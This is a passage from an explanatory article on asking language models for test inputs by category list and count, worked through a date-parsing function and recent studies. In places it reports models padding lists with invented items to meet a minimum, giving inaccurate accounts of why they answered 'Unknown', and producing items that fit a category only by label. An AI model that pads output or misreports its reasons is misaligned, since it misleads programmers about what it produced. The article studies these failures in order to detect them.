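One of the six date categories is empty, so e = 1/6. With the rates from *Padding to k* for an enforced minimum of one (82% without "N/A" and 30% with it), offering "N/A" helps if b is below about 10%. With GPT-5.5's rates from *PhantomFill* (100% and 0%), it helps if b is below 20%. If no category is empty, offering "N/A" can only do harm.

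This calculation treats both errors as equally bad, but a forced fit is usually worse because it looks like a completed test, while a false "none" leaves a visible gap that the programmer can question. That favours offering the option even when the numbers are close, provided that someone checks the gaps.

### Reasons and second attempts

Requiring a reason for each "none" makes the option less of a shortcut and gives the programmer something to check. The reason has to include a fact about the task, such as "The function receives no time or place", which the programmer can check against the code. "No suitable input exists" only repeats the claim. If the model writes "None: the supported range contains no 29 February" under leap day, the programmer can refute it with 2024-02-29.

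A reason that sounds sincere is weak evidence by itself. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" for answerable problems because of their own limitations or because the problem was unanswerable. The models gave the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

Asking the same question again doesn't help much either. In about two-thirds of the cases where a model had chosen "Unknown", it chose it again in all three repeat runs. The programmer would do better to open a new conversation, ask only for a leap-day input and leave out the none option.

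Asking for the category in a separate request also helps if the model left it blank because it came late in a long list. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting information from documents, describes small models that return a correctly structured form with most fields empty. A model with 800 million parameters was 2.1 times as accurate on the first quarter of the fields as on the last quarter. Blanks that cluster at the end of a list suggest that the model ran out of capacity, not that those categories are empty.

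Removing the none option brings back the pressure to invent something, so the second reply should never go straight into the test suite. Some software automatically sends a list that is too short back to the model, with an error message that repeats the minimum. When Barali and Paudel did this once for each short list, the share of lists with more entries than the document had true items rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3.

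The second reply is useful only as a candidate for the programmer to judge. A single true member proves that a category isn't empty, so 2024-02-29 would be enough for leap days. Another date with an offset would neither disprove nor prove the "none" under time zone. If the second attempt at a leap day returned 2024-02-28, the programmer would still not have a leap-day test, because that date isn't a leap day.

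## Items that fit their category only in name

If a model returns 2024-02-28 again when asked a second time for a leap day, the problem is category stretching, not an empty category. Naming a category makes its members more likely, but the model's usual items may also remain likely, and a new label or a few new words can make one of them look like an answer.

### How a category gets stretched

Sometimes the model puts a familiar item under a new label. If asked for a date at the edge of the supported range, it might give 1970-01-01. Programmers often see that date because Unix computers count time from it, but it isn't at the edge of a range that starts in year 1, which includes more than 700,000 earlier dates. Sample replies from Zhang, Xin and Zhong's outline experiment show something similar. GPT-5-mini was recommending a first phone for a teenager, and it chose the "iPhone SE (2022)"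 when the outline took a parent's point of view and the "iPhone SE (3rd gen)", which is the same phone, when the outline took a school IT administrator's.

The model can also repeat one idea and add each category's vocabulary. Under leap day it might write "2025-03-01, the day after February in a non-leap year", and under edge of the range "2025-03-31, the edge of the month". The notes sound relevant, but both are ordinary March dates. When Zhang, Xin and Zhong asked for a popular boy's name in Papua New Guinea, the sample replies without outlines gave John, Michael, David and Paul. Four replies with outlines gave John, Johan, Peter and Devid, in styles that ranged from a friendly tip to the speech of village elders. The evaluator counted 18 to 20 different answers in each set of 20 written from outlines, compared with 2 in the plain set. Some of that variety was real, since outlines built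 from separate keywords also produced Manu, Kumul and Kambu, but Devid is barely different from David.

A model may also widen the category until the item fits. If it takes "leap day" to mean "any date connected with leap years", 2024-02-28 and 2024-07-15 both qualify. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) had models turn structured car searches into ordinary sentences, and found that a search for five doors could become "3 or 5 doors".

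It is often impossible to tell from one entry which of these happened. The date 2024-02-28 could be a usual date with a new label or the result of a loose reading of the category. A clearer definition should help with a loose reading but may do little about a repeated idea.

Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, used the term *conceptual stretching* for what scholars did when they wanted to compare more countries but kept their old terms, letting the meanings blur until the new cases fitted. He preferred to drop a defining property openly and move to a broader term, for example from "civil service" to "administration" and then to "staff". He also thought a concept should exclude something, and complained that theorists of political "groups" never said what wasn't a group. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, accepted most of this but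 warned that applying the method strictly can destroy a useful category. They imagined six cases and six attributes, with each case lacking a different attribute. The cases clearly belong together, but a scholar who drops every attribute that some case lacks will have none left. Other categories, such as "democracy", are built around a central example, and scholars can honestly include partial cases in them by adding an adjective, as in "electoral democracy".

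### Measuring whether the category reaches the item

Zhang, Xin and Zhong propose a *transmission score* for how much of the variation in the instructions survives into the outputs:

T = I(Y; Z | X) / H(Z | X)

X is the request, Z is the specification added to it (an outline or a category), and Y is the output. H(Z | X), the entropy of the specifications, is the average number of bits needed to identify the one in use. I(Y; Z | X), the mutual information, is the number of those bits that the output reveals. The score is 0 if the output reveals nothing about its specification and 1 if it reveals the specification completely.

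Suppose the programmer flips a coin to decide whether to request an ordinary date or a leap day. The two categories are equally likely, so H is 1 bit. The model always answers the first request with 2025-03-03. It answers the second with 2024-02-29 half the time and with 2025-03-03 the other half. A quarter of all replies are then 2024-02-29, which reveals the category. The remaining three quarters are 2025-03-03, and for those the odds are two to one that the programmer requested an ordinary date, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. So

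T = (1 − 0.75 × 0.918) / 1 = 0.31

Three out of four replies are correct, but less than a third of the variation in the requests gets through.

Zhang, Xin and Zhong estimated the score on Qwen3-4B for outlines that the model wrote as a set, for outlines built from separate keywords, and for random strings used as seeds:

| Prompts | Outlines written as a set | Outlines built from keywords | Random strings |
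|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| *NoveltyBench* | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Arguments on debate topics | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Short stories | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Poems | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

These values are better for comparing methods than for measuring what share of an outline's information survived. The estimate divides the text's information per token by the outline's information per token. A text of about 200 words is much longer than a few keywords, so 0.55 doesn't mean that 55% of the outline's information survived. A low score doesn't mean little variety either. Poems had the lowest scores, but the judge rated Qwen3-4B's poems from outlines as more varied than its texts for any other set of prompts.

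A high score has a more serious limit, because an output can reveal its category without belonging to it. If the model answers every request for a leap day with 2024-02-28 and every request for an ordinary date with 2025-03-03, T is 1, although no leap day appears. T is also 1 if the two answers are "2025-03-03, a routine test" and "2025-03-03, a leap-day test", because the wording reveals the category even though the date is the same. Zhang, Xin and Zhong acknowledge that the score depends on how the researcher represents the outputs. If only the dates were scored, the second pair would get 0. Their prompt for the keyword outlines told the model to make every listed value identifiable from the text, which it could do with vocabulary alone.

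More than the vocabulary seems to have changed. The researchers also had GPT-5.3-Chat reduce each text to a short outline and compared the outlines. On everyday requests, the average distance between outlines of Qwen3-4B's texts rose from 0.13 to 0.24, nearly the same proportional increase as for the full texts (0.19 to 0.35). An outline can still mention tone or format, so this measure doesn't fully separate ideas from style.

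### How often it happens

The evidence is thin, and a search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that counted items that fit their category only in name in replies to a category list. The closest studies asked for one attribute or level at a time, or for items at set levels of difficulty.

Failure rates are highest for school questions. In *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context*, Uçar, Aldabe and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, both older models, for physics questions at the top three levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills from remembering up to creating. Teachers judged the level of each answerable question and placed 36% of the "analyse" questions, 39% of the "evaluate" questions and 35% of the "create" questions at the requested level. About 44% of the "analyse" questions tested only understanding.

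However, when a second teacher rated 90 of the questions, the two teachers chose the same level only 36.5% of the time. The models' questions matched the requested level about as often as the two teachers agreed with each other, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the mismatch came from the models.

An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, avoided this problem by using students' answers. They had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite write multiple-choice questions in sets of six, with two easy, two medium and two hard. This request combined a category list with a count, and every set had the right labels. Questions labelled hard were longer and more often contained digits. But across the 311 questions used in class, the correlation between the label and the share of wrong answers was only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship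 and 1 a perfect one. The models seem to have produced questions that only looked hard. This was a weak test, though, because students made no errors on about 70% of the questions, which left little difference in difficulty to detect.

Concrete attributes seem to cause less trouble. In *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce* (2026), Negri, Martínez Gómez and colleagues had a 2024 version of Claude Haiku rewrite 2,000 product listings, usually to change or remove one attribute such as colour or material. Human raters found valid attribute values in 96.5% of the results and consistent use of the attribute in more than 90%. Editing an existing listing is easier than inventing an item, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for invented items.

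The car searches lie in between, but the study doesn't give an overall rate. Ventirozos and colleagues took 9,000 of the generated sentences and examined the 927 that none of their search programs could interpret perfectly. Three AI judges decided that 37% of these had drifted from the original search, most often by leaving out a requirement. Nobody checked the other sentences, some of which may also have drifted.

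Anyone can check a calendar to see whether a date is a leap day, so this category is more like a colour than a level of difficulty. This is a reason to expect fewer errors with dates than with "hard" questions, but the studies used different models and judges, so comparing their rates directly would be misleading.

### Definitions and near misses

The cheapest protection is a one-line membership test for each category, with an example that comes close but doesn't count. For the date function, these could be:

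| Category | Membership test | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary date | A supported date other than 29 February and the two ends of the range | 2024-02-29 |
| Malformed text | Text that doesn't follow the pattern YYYY-MM-DD | 2025-04-31 |
| Impossible day | The right pattern, but a day that isn't in the calendar | 2024-02-29 |
| Leap day | 29 February in a year that has 366 days | 2024-02-28 |
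| Edge of the range | A date with no supported date before it, or none after it | 1970-01-01 |

A near miss shows what a category excludes, which Sartori thought a concept should make clear. The best near miss is the wrong item the model is most likely to give, so an entry from an earlier failed reply is a good choice. None of the studies above measured whether near misses reduce stretching, but including one adds only a few words to the prompt.

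A membership test can widen a category by accident. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines written rules for sorting reports of violence. The definition of "assassination" required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended the label to bodies found with bullet wounds or marks of torture. An unexplained killing could then count as an assassination. Someone writing a list can check for this problem by trying to think of an item that passes the test but shouldn't count.

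Some categories can't have such a strict test. A "funny slogan" might use a pun, exaggeration or an unexpected ending, and requiring all three would rule out most good jokes. Following Collier and Mahon, the author could require any one of them, or give a central example and accept slogans that resemble it.

### Hiding the label from a second judge

A judge who sees "Leap day: 2024-02-28" may accept it because the label sounds right. In *blind relabelling*, the programmer removes the labels and comments, shuffles the items, and has the judge assign each one to a category using the membership tests. This method checks the items, whereas Simula's critic step checks the categories. The judge also needs the choice "none of these", or it too will have to force items into categories they don't fit.

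Ventirozos and colleagues hid from their judges which model and type of prompt had produced each sentence, but showed them the search it was supposed to express. Hiding the source prevents favouritism towards a model, but a judge who knows the intended search may still read a sentence generously.

A short program can check dates against every test in the table, but slogans and stories need a person or another model to judge them. A model may rely on a category's name and ignore the written definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) separates the effects of names and definitions by reassigning the definitions to different labels. The programmer could do the same on a few items, for example by attaching the leap-day definition to the label "ordinary date" and checking where the model puts 2024-02-29. Replacing all the names with codes isn't always better, since *When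 F1 Is Not Enough* reports higher scores with the name "Other" than with an anonymous label.

Suppose the programmer sends the list of five categories in 20 new conversations and has a judge relabel all 100 inputs. The illustrative results below form a *confusion table*, with the requested categories in the rows and the judge's categories in the columns:

| Requested | Ordinary | Malformed | Impossible | Leap day | Edge | Correct |
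|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary date | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Malformed text | 0 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Impossible day | 0 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Leap day | 6 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 60% |
| Edge of the range | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 55% |

The diagonal adds up to 78, so the model put 78% of the inputs in the right category. The "ordinary" column contains 35 inputs, although the programmer requested only 20. The other 15 are ordinary dates that the model labeled as something else, such as 2024-02-28 or 1970-01-01, and they make up most of the 22 errors. Five more errors are mix-ups between malformed text and impossible days. For example, the model labeled 2025-13-45 as malformed, although it has the right pattern. These mix-ups go in both directions, which suggests that the definitions of the two categories need revision. The last two errors are dates such as 2025-02-29,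 which the model offered as a leap day although 2025 is not a leap year.

The overall figure hides how rarely a whole reply is right. If errors in different rows are independent, the chance that one reply fills all five categories correctly is

1.00 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.55 = 25%

Going by the labels alone, all 20 replies would be complete.

For categories with a natural order, it also helps to record how far each item falls from its intended category. In *From Memorization to Creation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) number the six Bloom levels and subtract the intended level from the one that AI judges assign. An "evaluate" question that only tests memory then counts as a larger failure than one that is a single level off. They discard cases on which the judges don't agree well enough, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but may also remove the borderline items, where a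 category is most likely to have been stretched to fit.

The judge makes mistakes too. One of the car-search researchers checked 100 sentences, of which the AI judges had flagged about 40 as drifted. The researcher agreed with 24 of those and found one that the judges had missed, which suggests that about 25% of the hard cases had drifted, not 37%. The programmer should read the flagged items before blaming the model that wrote them, and can add a few items whose category is known to measure how often the judge is wrong.

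Disagreements between two judges can show where the definitions are unclear. *Between the Commits* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 independently classify 100 instructions, then used their disagreements to add notes on borderline cases. On instructions not used in this process, the models' agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A person who classified 55 instructions agreed less with the models (0.71 and 0.72). The two models may therefore share some readings that a person would reject, so a person should check a sample even when the models agree.

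Blind relabelling can miss a repeated idea. If a slogan for parents and a slogan about price use the same joke, a judge may still place each in the correct category. To find the repetition, someone has to cross out the words specific to each category and compare what is left.

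## Wording a request that combines categories and a count

Blind relabelling catches stretched entries after the model has written them, but the wording of the request can prevent many of them. The prompt below combines a category list with a count to get test inputs for the date function.

> I'm testing a function that takes a date as text in the form YYYY-MM-DD and returns the day of the week. It supports the years 1 to 9999 and should reject everything else. I want inputs that could each expose an error.
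>
> Give at least one input for each category, plus two extra for malformed text and one extra each for impossible day and leap day.
>
> - Ordinary date: a supported date that isn't 29 February or either end of the range. Not 2024-02-29.
> - Malformed text: text that doesn't follow the pattern YYYY-MM-DD. Not 2025-04-31.
> - Impossible day: the right pattern, but a day that isn't in the calendar. Not 2024-02-29.
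> - Leap day: 29 February in a leap year. Not 2024-02-28.
> - Edge of the range: the first or last supported date. Not 1970-01-01.
> - Time zone: an input whose correct weekday depends on a time zone. Not a date with an offset added.
>
> If no input fits a category, write "none" and the fact about the function that rules it out. If you aren't sure, write "unsure" instead.
>
> Then give up to three inputs that fit no category above but could still expose an error.
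>
> No two inputs should expose the same error, even under different categories.

### What each clause prevents and what it costs

The opening paragraph gives the purpose. Without it, the model could take "different" to mean "not the same date", and the five March dates would qualify. Stating a purpose also narrows the search, so a model looking for wrong answers may pass over inputs that would only make the function slow.

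The membership tests and near misses guard against category stretching, but they make the prompt longer, and a mistake in a test will affect every reply. If the programmer had defined a leap day as 29 February in any year divisible by four, the model could follow the definition and offer 1900-02-29, a day that never existed.

Requiring at least one input for each category keeps rare kinds such as leap days from being left out, but it uses an input on every category, however unimportant. It also pressures the AI to fill empty categories, so the request has to allow "none" as an answer. The programmer then has to read the reasons and look into any "none" that seems wrong.

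Open slots let the model add something the list's author forgot, though they don't replace a proper test for omissions. Asking for "up to three" items helps because asking for exactly three could produce padding.

The last clause deals with one idea appearing under several labels. For example, 1900-02-29 is an impossible day and 1900-03-01 is an ordinary date, but both would probably expose the same error, a function that treats 1900 as a leap year. A model might apply the clause too broadly, though, and drop an input that tests something different. The inputs 2024-02-29 and 2023-02-29 both concern leap years, but one tests whether the function accepts a real date and the other whether it rejects a false one.

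The prompt doesn't mention a total. If it asked for exactly 12 inputs, a model that correctly reported "none" for one category might add extra inputs elsewhere to reach 12, or might avoid answering "none" at all.

*FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a tool that helps designers develop ideas, uses a prompt of this kind. The tool first has a model write ten broad categories of solution, then check them for overlaps and gaps. A third prompt asks for exactly five ideas in each category that differ substantially from one another. It has no rule against repeating an idea across categories and doesn't offer the option of answering "none", although another of the tool's prompts lets the model answer "No concept found". In a study with 20 design and engineering professionals, experts rated the ideas developed with FlexMind higher than those developed with ChatGPT. The study tested the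 whole tool, including its features for finding and fixing weaknesses, so it doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

### Equal shares or shares by frequency

FlexMind's five ideas per category are an example of equal shares. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, use a looser version to generate questions for comparing language models. They combine attributes such as topic and difficulty and treat every combination as a category. With N questions and |S| categories, each category gets at least

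⌊N / |S|⌋

questions, where the brackets mean rounding down. The remaining questions go where they best balance the totals for each attribute. A coverage report then lists how many questions each category actually received.

For 12 date inputs and six categories, the formula gives two inputs per category, including two for time zone, which has no members. When there are more categories than items, the guaranteed minimum is zero, as with 100 inputs and the 112 combinations from the three crossed lists.

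The main alternative is to give larger categories more items, as SimpleStrat does by drawing them in proportion to their estimated shares of the valid answers. If a category contains m of the M valid answers and the model chooses evenly within it, every answer has the same probability:

(m / M) × (1 / m) = 1 / M

Users sometimes want something other than an even spread over answers. Wong and colleagues give the example of baby names. US records for 2015 contain 18,993 different girls' names and 13,959 boys' names, so an even spread would make 58% of the suggestions girls' names. A user who wants half of each can change the proportions, because SimpleStrat keeps them in readable form.

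SimpleStrat also assumes that its ways of dividing the answers are independent of one another. If the model estimates that 10% of inputs are blank and 5% are leap days, multiplying the two means that 0.5% of the requests would be for a blank leap day, which can't exist.

Random draws can leave categories out of a small set. Twelve draws will miss a category with a 3% share 69% of the time, so SimpleStrat is better suited to hundreds of draws than to a dozen.

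### When dividing the inputs does worse than chance

Software testers have debated for decades whether dividing inputs into categories is worth the effort. They compare this method, called *partition testing*, with *random testing*, in which a program draws inputs from the whole range.

If the function fails on a share θ of random inputs, the formula used earlier for separate calls gives the chance that n random tests expose at least one failure:

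1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

With partition testing, let nᵢ be the number of tests from category i and θᵢ the share of that category's inputs that fail. The chance becomes

1 − Π (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

where Π means multiplying over all the categories.

Suppose 93% of the dates that users enter are ordinary, 6% are malformed, 0.9% are impossible days, 0.07% are leap days and 0.03% are at the edge of the range. The share for leap days is close to their share of the calendar, and the other figures are illustrative. Two different errors then give opposite results:

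| Error in the function | Chance that five random inputs expose it | Chance that one input per category exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every leap day | 0.35% | 100% |
| Gets a fifth of ordinary dates wrong | 64% | 20% |

The categories help greatly in the top row, because one of them contains all the failures and almost nothing else. They do harm in the bottom row, because four of the five inputs go to categories that have no failures.

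Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, used simulations and experiments to compare random testing with partition testing, which divides the inputs into categories. In their simulations, most categories rarely failed and a few almost always did, which should have favoured partition testing. But partition testing did only slightly better, and they concluded that random testing could find more errors for the same money if dividing the inputs was expensive.

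That result surprised Hamlet and Taylor. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), they tried to overturn it by varying the simulation. In all their variations on the original model, random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In the case Duran and Ntafos had examined, 32 random tests matched 25 partition tests. The gap widened when Hamlet and Taylor made the categories with high failure rates harder for random inputs to hit, and in one such case random testing was 77% as effective. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by putting more tests where failures are likely. It mattered much less whether all the inputs in a category behaved alike, although that is the usual reason for testing one member of each.

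They therefore proposed *suspicion testing*, which concentrates on code that someone has reason to distrust, such as code by the least experienced programmer on a project or code that has failed before.

Hamlet and Taylor pointed out that the simulations had their own bias. In the case they reproduced, an average of 4% of inputs failed, far more than should fail in a released program. Random testing looks good when failures are that common. Leap days favour categories much more, since they are rare and programmers know in advance that they cause trouble.

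Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used mathematical analysis instead of simulation. They found that partition testing could be better than random testing, equal to it or many times worse, depending on where the failures lay. It was never worse if all the categories were the same size and received the same number of tests. Chen and Yu (1994) extended this analysis in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, and their work led to the more general rule that partition testing is never worse if the number of tests in each category is proportional to the category's size.

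When each category gets tests in proportion to its size, the chance of missing every failure is the nth power of the geometric mean of the categories' success rates, weighted by size, where n is the total number of tests. When the tests are chosen at random, the chance is the nth power of the arithmetic mean with the same weights. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so proportional tests are never more likely than random tests to miss every failure.

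*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), a survey of the debate, also reports that only proportional shares give this guarantee for every program. But 12 inputs can't follow the rule exactly, because the edge of the range makes up 0.03% of the inputs in the example and would get its first test only in a set of about 3,300.

For small sets, the survey describes an algorithm that starts with one test for each category, then assigns each further test to the category with the fewest tests relative to its size. This gives the best worst-case result, measured by the expected number of failures, when the tester doesn't know where the failures are and there aren't too many of them. Chen and colleagues accept that a tester who knows something about where the failures are may do better with a different allocation.

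"Size" also needs a careful definition. In these proofs, it means the number of possible inputs, and there are vastly more malformed texts than dates. Following the rule literally would therefore devote nearly the whole budget to malformed texts. Measuring size by how often users enter each kind of input avoids this, but then ordinary dates take up nearly the whole budget.

None of these studies used a language model, and a model tends to repeat certain items whether it is asked for a number of items or for one from each category. A category list probably improves more on a bare count than on random testing. But repeating the list may never expose an error that affects only dates before 1970, because the model may give the same ordinary date every time.

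### A budget of twelve inputs

The programmer divides the 12 inputs into one for each of the five categories with members, four extra inputs and three open slots. The time-zone category uses none of the 12 if the model correctly marks it as empty.

The programmer needs some measure of risk to decide where the four extra inputs should go. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Tsoukalas and colleagues (1993) that makes the number of tests in a category proportional to the cost of a failure times the probability that a random input falls in that category. This accounts for harm and frequency but not for the programmer's suspicions, which mattered most in Hamlet and Taylor's simulations.

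A rough alternative is to give each category two scores from 1 to 3, one for the chance that another input would fail even if the first passed, and one for the harm such a failure would do, including how many users it would affect. Each category's share of the four extra inputs is the product of its two scores divided by the sum of all the products, which is 25 here. The last two columns show the final number of inputs and what a good reply might contain.

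| Category | Chance | Harm | Share of the four extra | Total | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary date | 1 | 2 | 0.32 | 1 | 2025-03-03 |
| Malformed text | 3 | 3 | 1.44 | 3 | 03/03/2025, 2025-3-3, 2025-03-03+09:00 |
| Impossible day | 3 | 2 | 0.96 | 2 | 2025-04-31, 1900-02-29 |
| Leap day | 2 | 3 | 0.96 | 2 | 2024-02-29, 2000-02-29 |
| Edge of the range | 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 9999-12-31 |
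| Time zone | – | – | – | 0 | None: the function receives no time or place |
| Open slots | – | – | – | 3 | A null value, the number 20250303, 0000-12-31 |

Rounding the shares down assigns one extra input to malformed text. The other three go to the categories with the largest leftover fractions, which are impossible day, leap day and malformed text again.

The extra inputs are useful because they test something new. For example, a function that wrongly leaves the leap day out of every century year would pass 2024-02-29 but fail 2000-02-29. One of the inputs in the open slots, 0000-12-31, is the day before the first supported date. The other two aren't text, which suggests that the next version of the list should have a category for non-text inputs.

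Here is how the other rules would have divided the same nine category inputs:

| Category | Equal shares | By frequency | One each, rest by frequency | One each, rest by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary date | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Malformed text | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Impossible day | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Leap day | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Edge of the range | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are guesses, but the result doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. If the programmer raised the scores for ordinary dates to 2 for chance and 3 for harm, only one input would move, from malformed text to ordinary dates.

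The single ordinary date is the obvious weakness, because it would usually miss the error in the bottom row of the earlier table. A short program would be a better remedy than a few more dates from the AI, since it can draw thousands at random and compare the function's answers with those of a separate calendar library. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, by Böhme and Paul, shows how effective such quick tests can be by comparing them with an ideal systematic method that never tests the same kind of behaviour twice. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the ideal method must take less than 41 milliseconds per test to show faster that a program works for 90% of its inputs. A request to an AI takes much longer than that, so it makes sense to save it for cases that random dates would seldom include.

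Passing on all 12 inputs wouldn't show that the function is reliable in daily use. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that passing one test in each of 100 categories gives high confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 25 uses will fail. Estimating a failure rate takes a large random sample of real inputs, which neither a count nor a list of categories provides.

### One prompt or one call per category

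For a dozen items, a single prompt is usually better than separate calls. With separate calls, the model can't apply the rule against repeating an error across categories unless the programmer copies the earlier items into each new request.

When each category gets its own call, none comes late in a long list, where some small models tend to leave blanks. Separate calls also keep the items under one label from influencing those under the next. A reasonable compromise is to start with one prompt for all the categories and make separate calls only for those that come back blank, wrong or doubtful.

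Separate calls are even more useful for large sets, because a single reply can't hold ten thousand items. The extra work of planning also matters less. SimpleStrat, for example, chooses its categories and estimates their shares once per request, then reuses them for every draw. Since the prompts differ, the answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, where a model would normally give the same reply each time. This suits tasks such as writing code, where a higher temperature can introduce errors.

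### Showing the list before or after a free attempt

A list at the start of a request may limit the model's answers to what is on it, as the list of problems seems to have limited people's answers in Schuman and Scott's survey.

The programmer can avoid this by first asking for 12 inputs without a list. If a useful input fits no category, the programmer can put it in one of the open slots or add a category for it, then send the full prompt in a new conversation.

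Doing both steps in one conversation is quicker but riskier, because a model that has already written 2024-02-28 may reuse that date for the label "leap day" instead of giving an actual leap day. The free attempt also takes an extra request and some reading time, which is hard to justify for a list that has already worked well several times.

### Plain text or a fixed format

Programs often need a reply in JSON, but asking for JSON can change the answers as well as their layout. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested this in July 2026 with 30 prompts such as "Name a tree" and one that said only "Pick a word". Each of the 44 models answered each prompt four times in each format, always in a new conversation. Only the closing instruction changed, for example from "Reply with one word only" to a request for JSON.

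Parikh measured, in bits, how unusual each answer was compared with the other 43 models' answers. An answer that makes up half of the others' replies scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores about 2. The average fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON. The middle column below shows the change for each format, counting only models that used the format correctly at least 90% of the time. The last column shows how often the models answered "Pick a word" with "serendipity", the most common choice.

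| Format | Change from plain text, in bits | Share answering "serendipity" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 (not significant) | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 (not significant) | 52% |
| Answer in square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

On "Pick a word", JSON also cut the number of different words from 52 to 36. Parikh suspects that models learn to give conventional answers in JSON and XML, another data format, partly because they practise using software tools in those formats during training. Most of the effect comes from requesting JSON rather than from software that enforces the format. Among the 36 models that supported enforcement, requesting JSON lowered the average from 1.79 to 1.56 bits, and enforcing it lowered the average only slightly further, to 1.53.

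The effect also varied by model. Only six models individually changed by a statistically significant amount, all towards more common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the most, from 2.63 to 1.32 bits. For some models, the most common answer changed. For example, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in 20 plain-text replies but named it in all 20 JSON replies.

The headline figures measure how much models agree with each other, so they overstate the problem for someone using one model. The number of different answers a model gave, divided by its number of replies, fell only from 0.42 to 0.39 on average. It fell further for some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 0.56 to 0.42). All the answers were single words from separate conversations, so the study doesn't show what happens to a list of 12 items in one reply. Parikh also tried only one wording for each format.

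Where the format matters little, plain text is still the safer choice. If a program needs JSON, the programmer can ask for the items in plain text and convert them with a second request or a short script. The extra step takes a little time and may introduce copying errors. If the items must arrive as JSON in one step, each category's entry needs a field for its status ("item", "none" or "unsure") and another for the reason. Otherwise the form would require an item where the prompt allows none. Parikh notes that lower variety does no harm where only one answer is correct, such as when a program copies a date out of an invoice.

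### Matching the request to the purpose

| Purpose | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Five Spanish-speaking countries for a quiz | A count |
| Slogans for a person to choose from | A count, with a clause saying how they should differ |
| One known risk for each department in a report | A list with a none option |
| Test inputs for a function | A list with a minimum of one each, extra items by risk and open slots |
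| Ideas in a field the user doesn't know well | A count first, then a list built partly from the results |
| Thousands of training texts | A list with chosen shares and separate calls |

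## Checking whether the finished set is varied

A model can write 12 items, or something under every category label, without the items differing in ways that matter, so someone has to compare them. Researchers usually measure the distance between the items' embeddings, count the categories the items cover, or ask a judge whether each pair differs meaningfully. These methods can give conflicting results, even for a set of six items.

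### Two sets of six dates

Suppose the programmer asks for "six different inputs" in one conversation and sends the original six-category list in another. Both of the made-up replies below are better than a series of dates in March.

| Six different inputs | One input from each category |
|---|---|
| 2025-03-03 | Ordinary date: 2025-03-03 |
| 2024-02-29 | Malformed text: 03/03/2025 |
| 2000-02-29 | Impossible day: 2025-04-31 |
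| 1900-03-01 | Leap day: 2024-02-29 |
| 1969-12-31 | Edge of the range: 9999-12-31 |
| 2025-02-29 | Time zone: 2025-03-03 (user in Tokyo) |

The values of a real embedding depend on the trained model that produces it. A crude substitute that anyone can check by hand is to count how often each character appears, so 2025-03-03 becomes three 0s, two 2s, two 3s, one 5 and two hyphens. With these counts in place of embeddings, and leaving out the comment about Tokyo, the average distance between pairs is nearly the same in both columns, at 0.34 for the left and 0.35 for the right. Including the comment raises the right column's average to 0.42, although the function would receive the same date.

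For the pairwise judgement, two inputs differ meaningfully if a plausible error would show up on one but not the other. All six inputs in the left column differ meaningfully from one another. For example, 1969-12-31 would expose a function that can't handle dates before 1970, and 2025-02-29 would expose one that accepts 29 February in every year. The right column has only five different inputs, because the time-zone entry repeats the ordinary date.

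| Measure | Six different inputs | One from each category | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, from character counts | 0.34 | 0.35 | Neither |
| Categories covered, of the five with members | 3 | 5 | One from each category |
| Meaningfully different inputs | 6 | 5 | Six different inputs |

Which set is better depends on the purpose. The left column contains no malformed text, and the right column would not catch a function that treats 1900 as a leap year.

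### Where embeddings go wrong

People word the same idea in many ways. In an example from Deng and colleagues' fitness ideas, one person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day to strengthen the body, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day, especially apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. These nearly identical ideas had a similarity score of only 0.37, where 1 means identical. A model may also describe different ideas in the same way. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both proposed by a model, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app.

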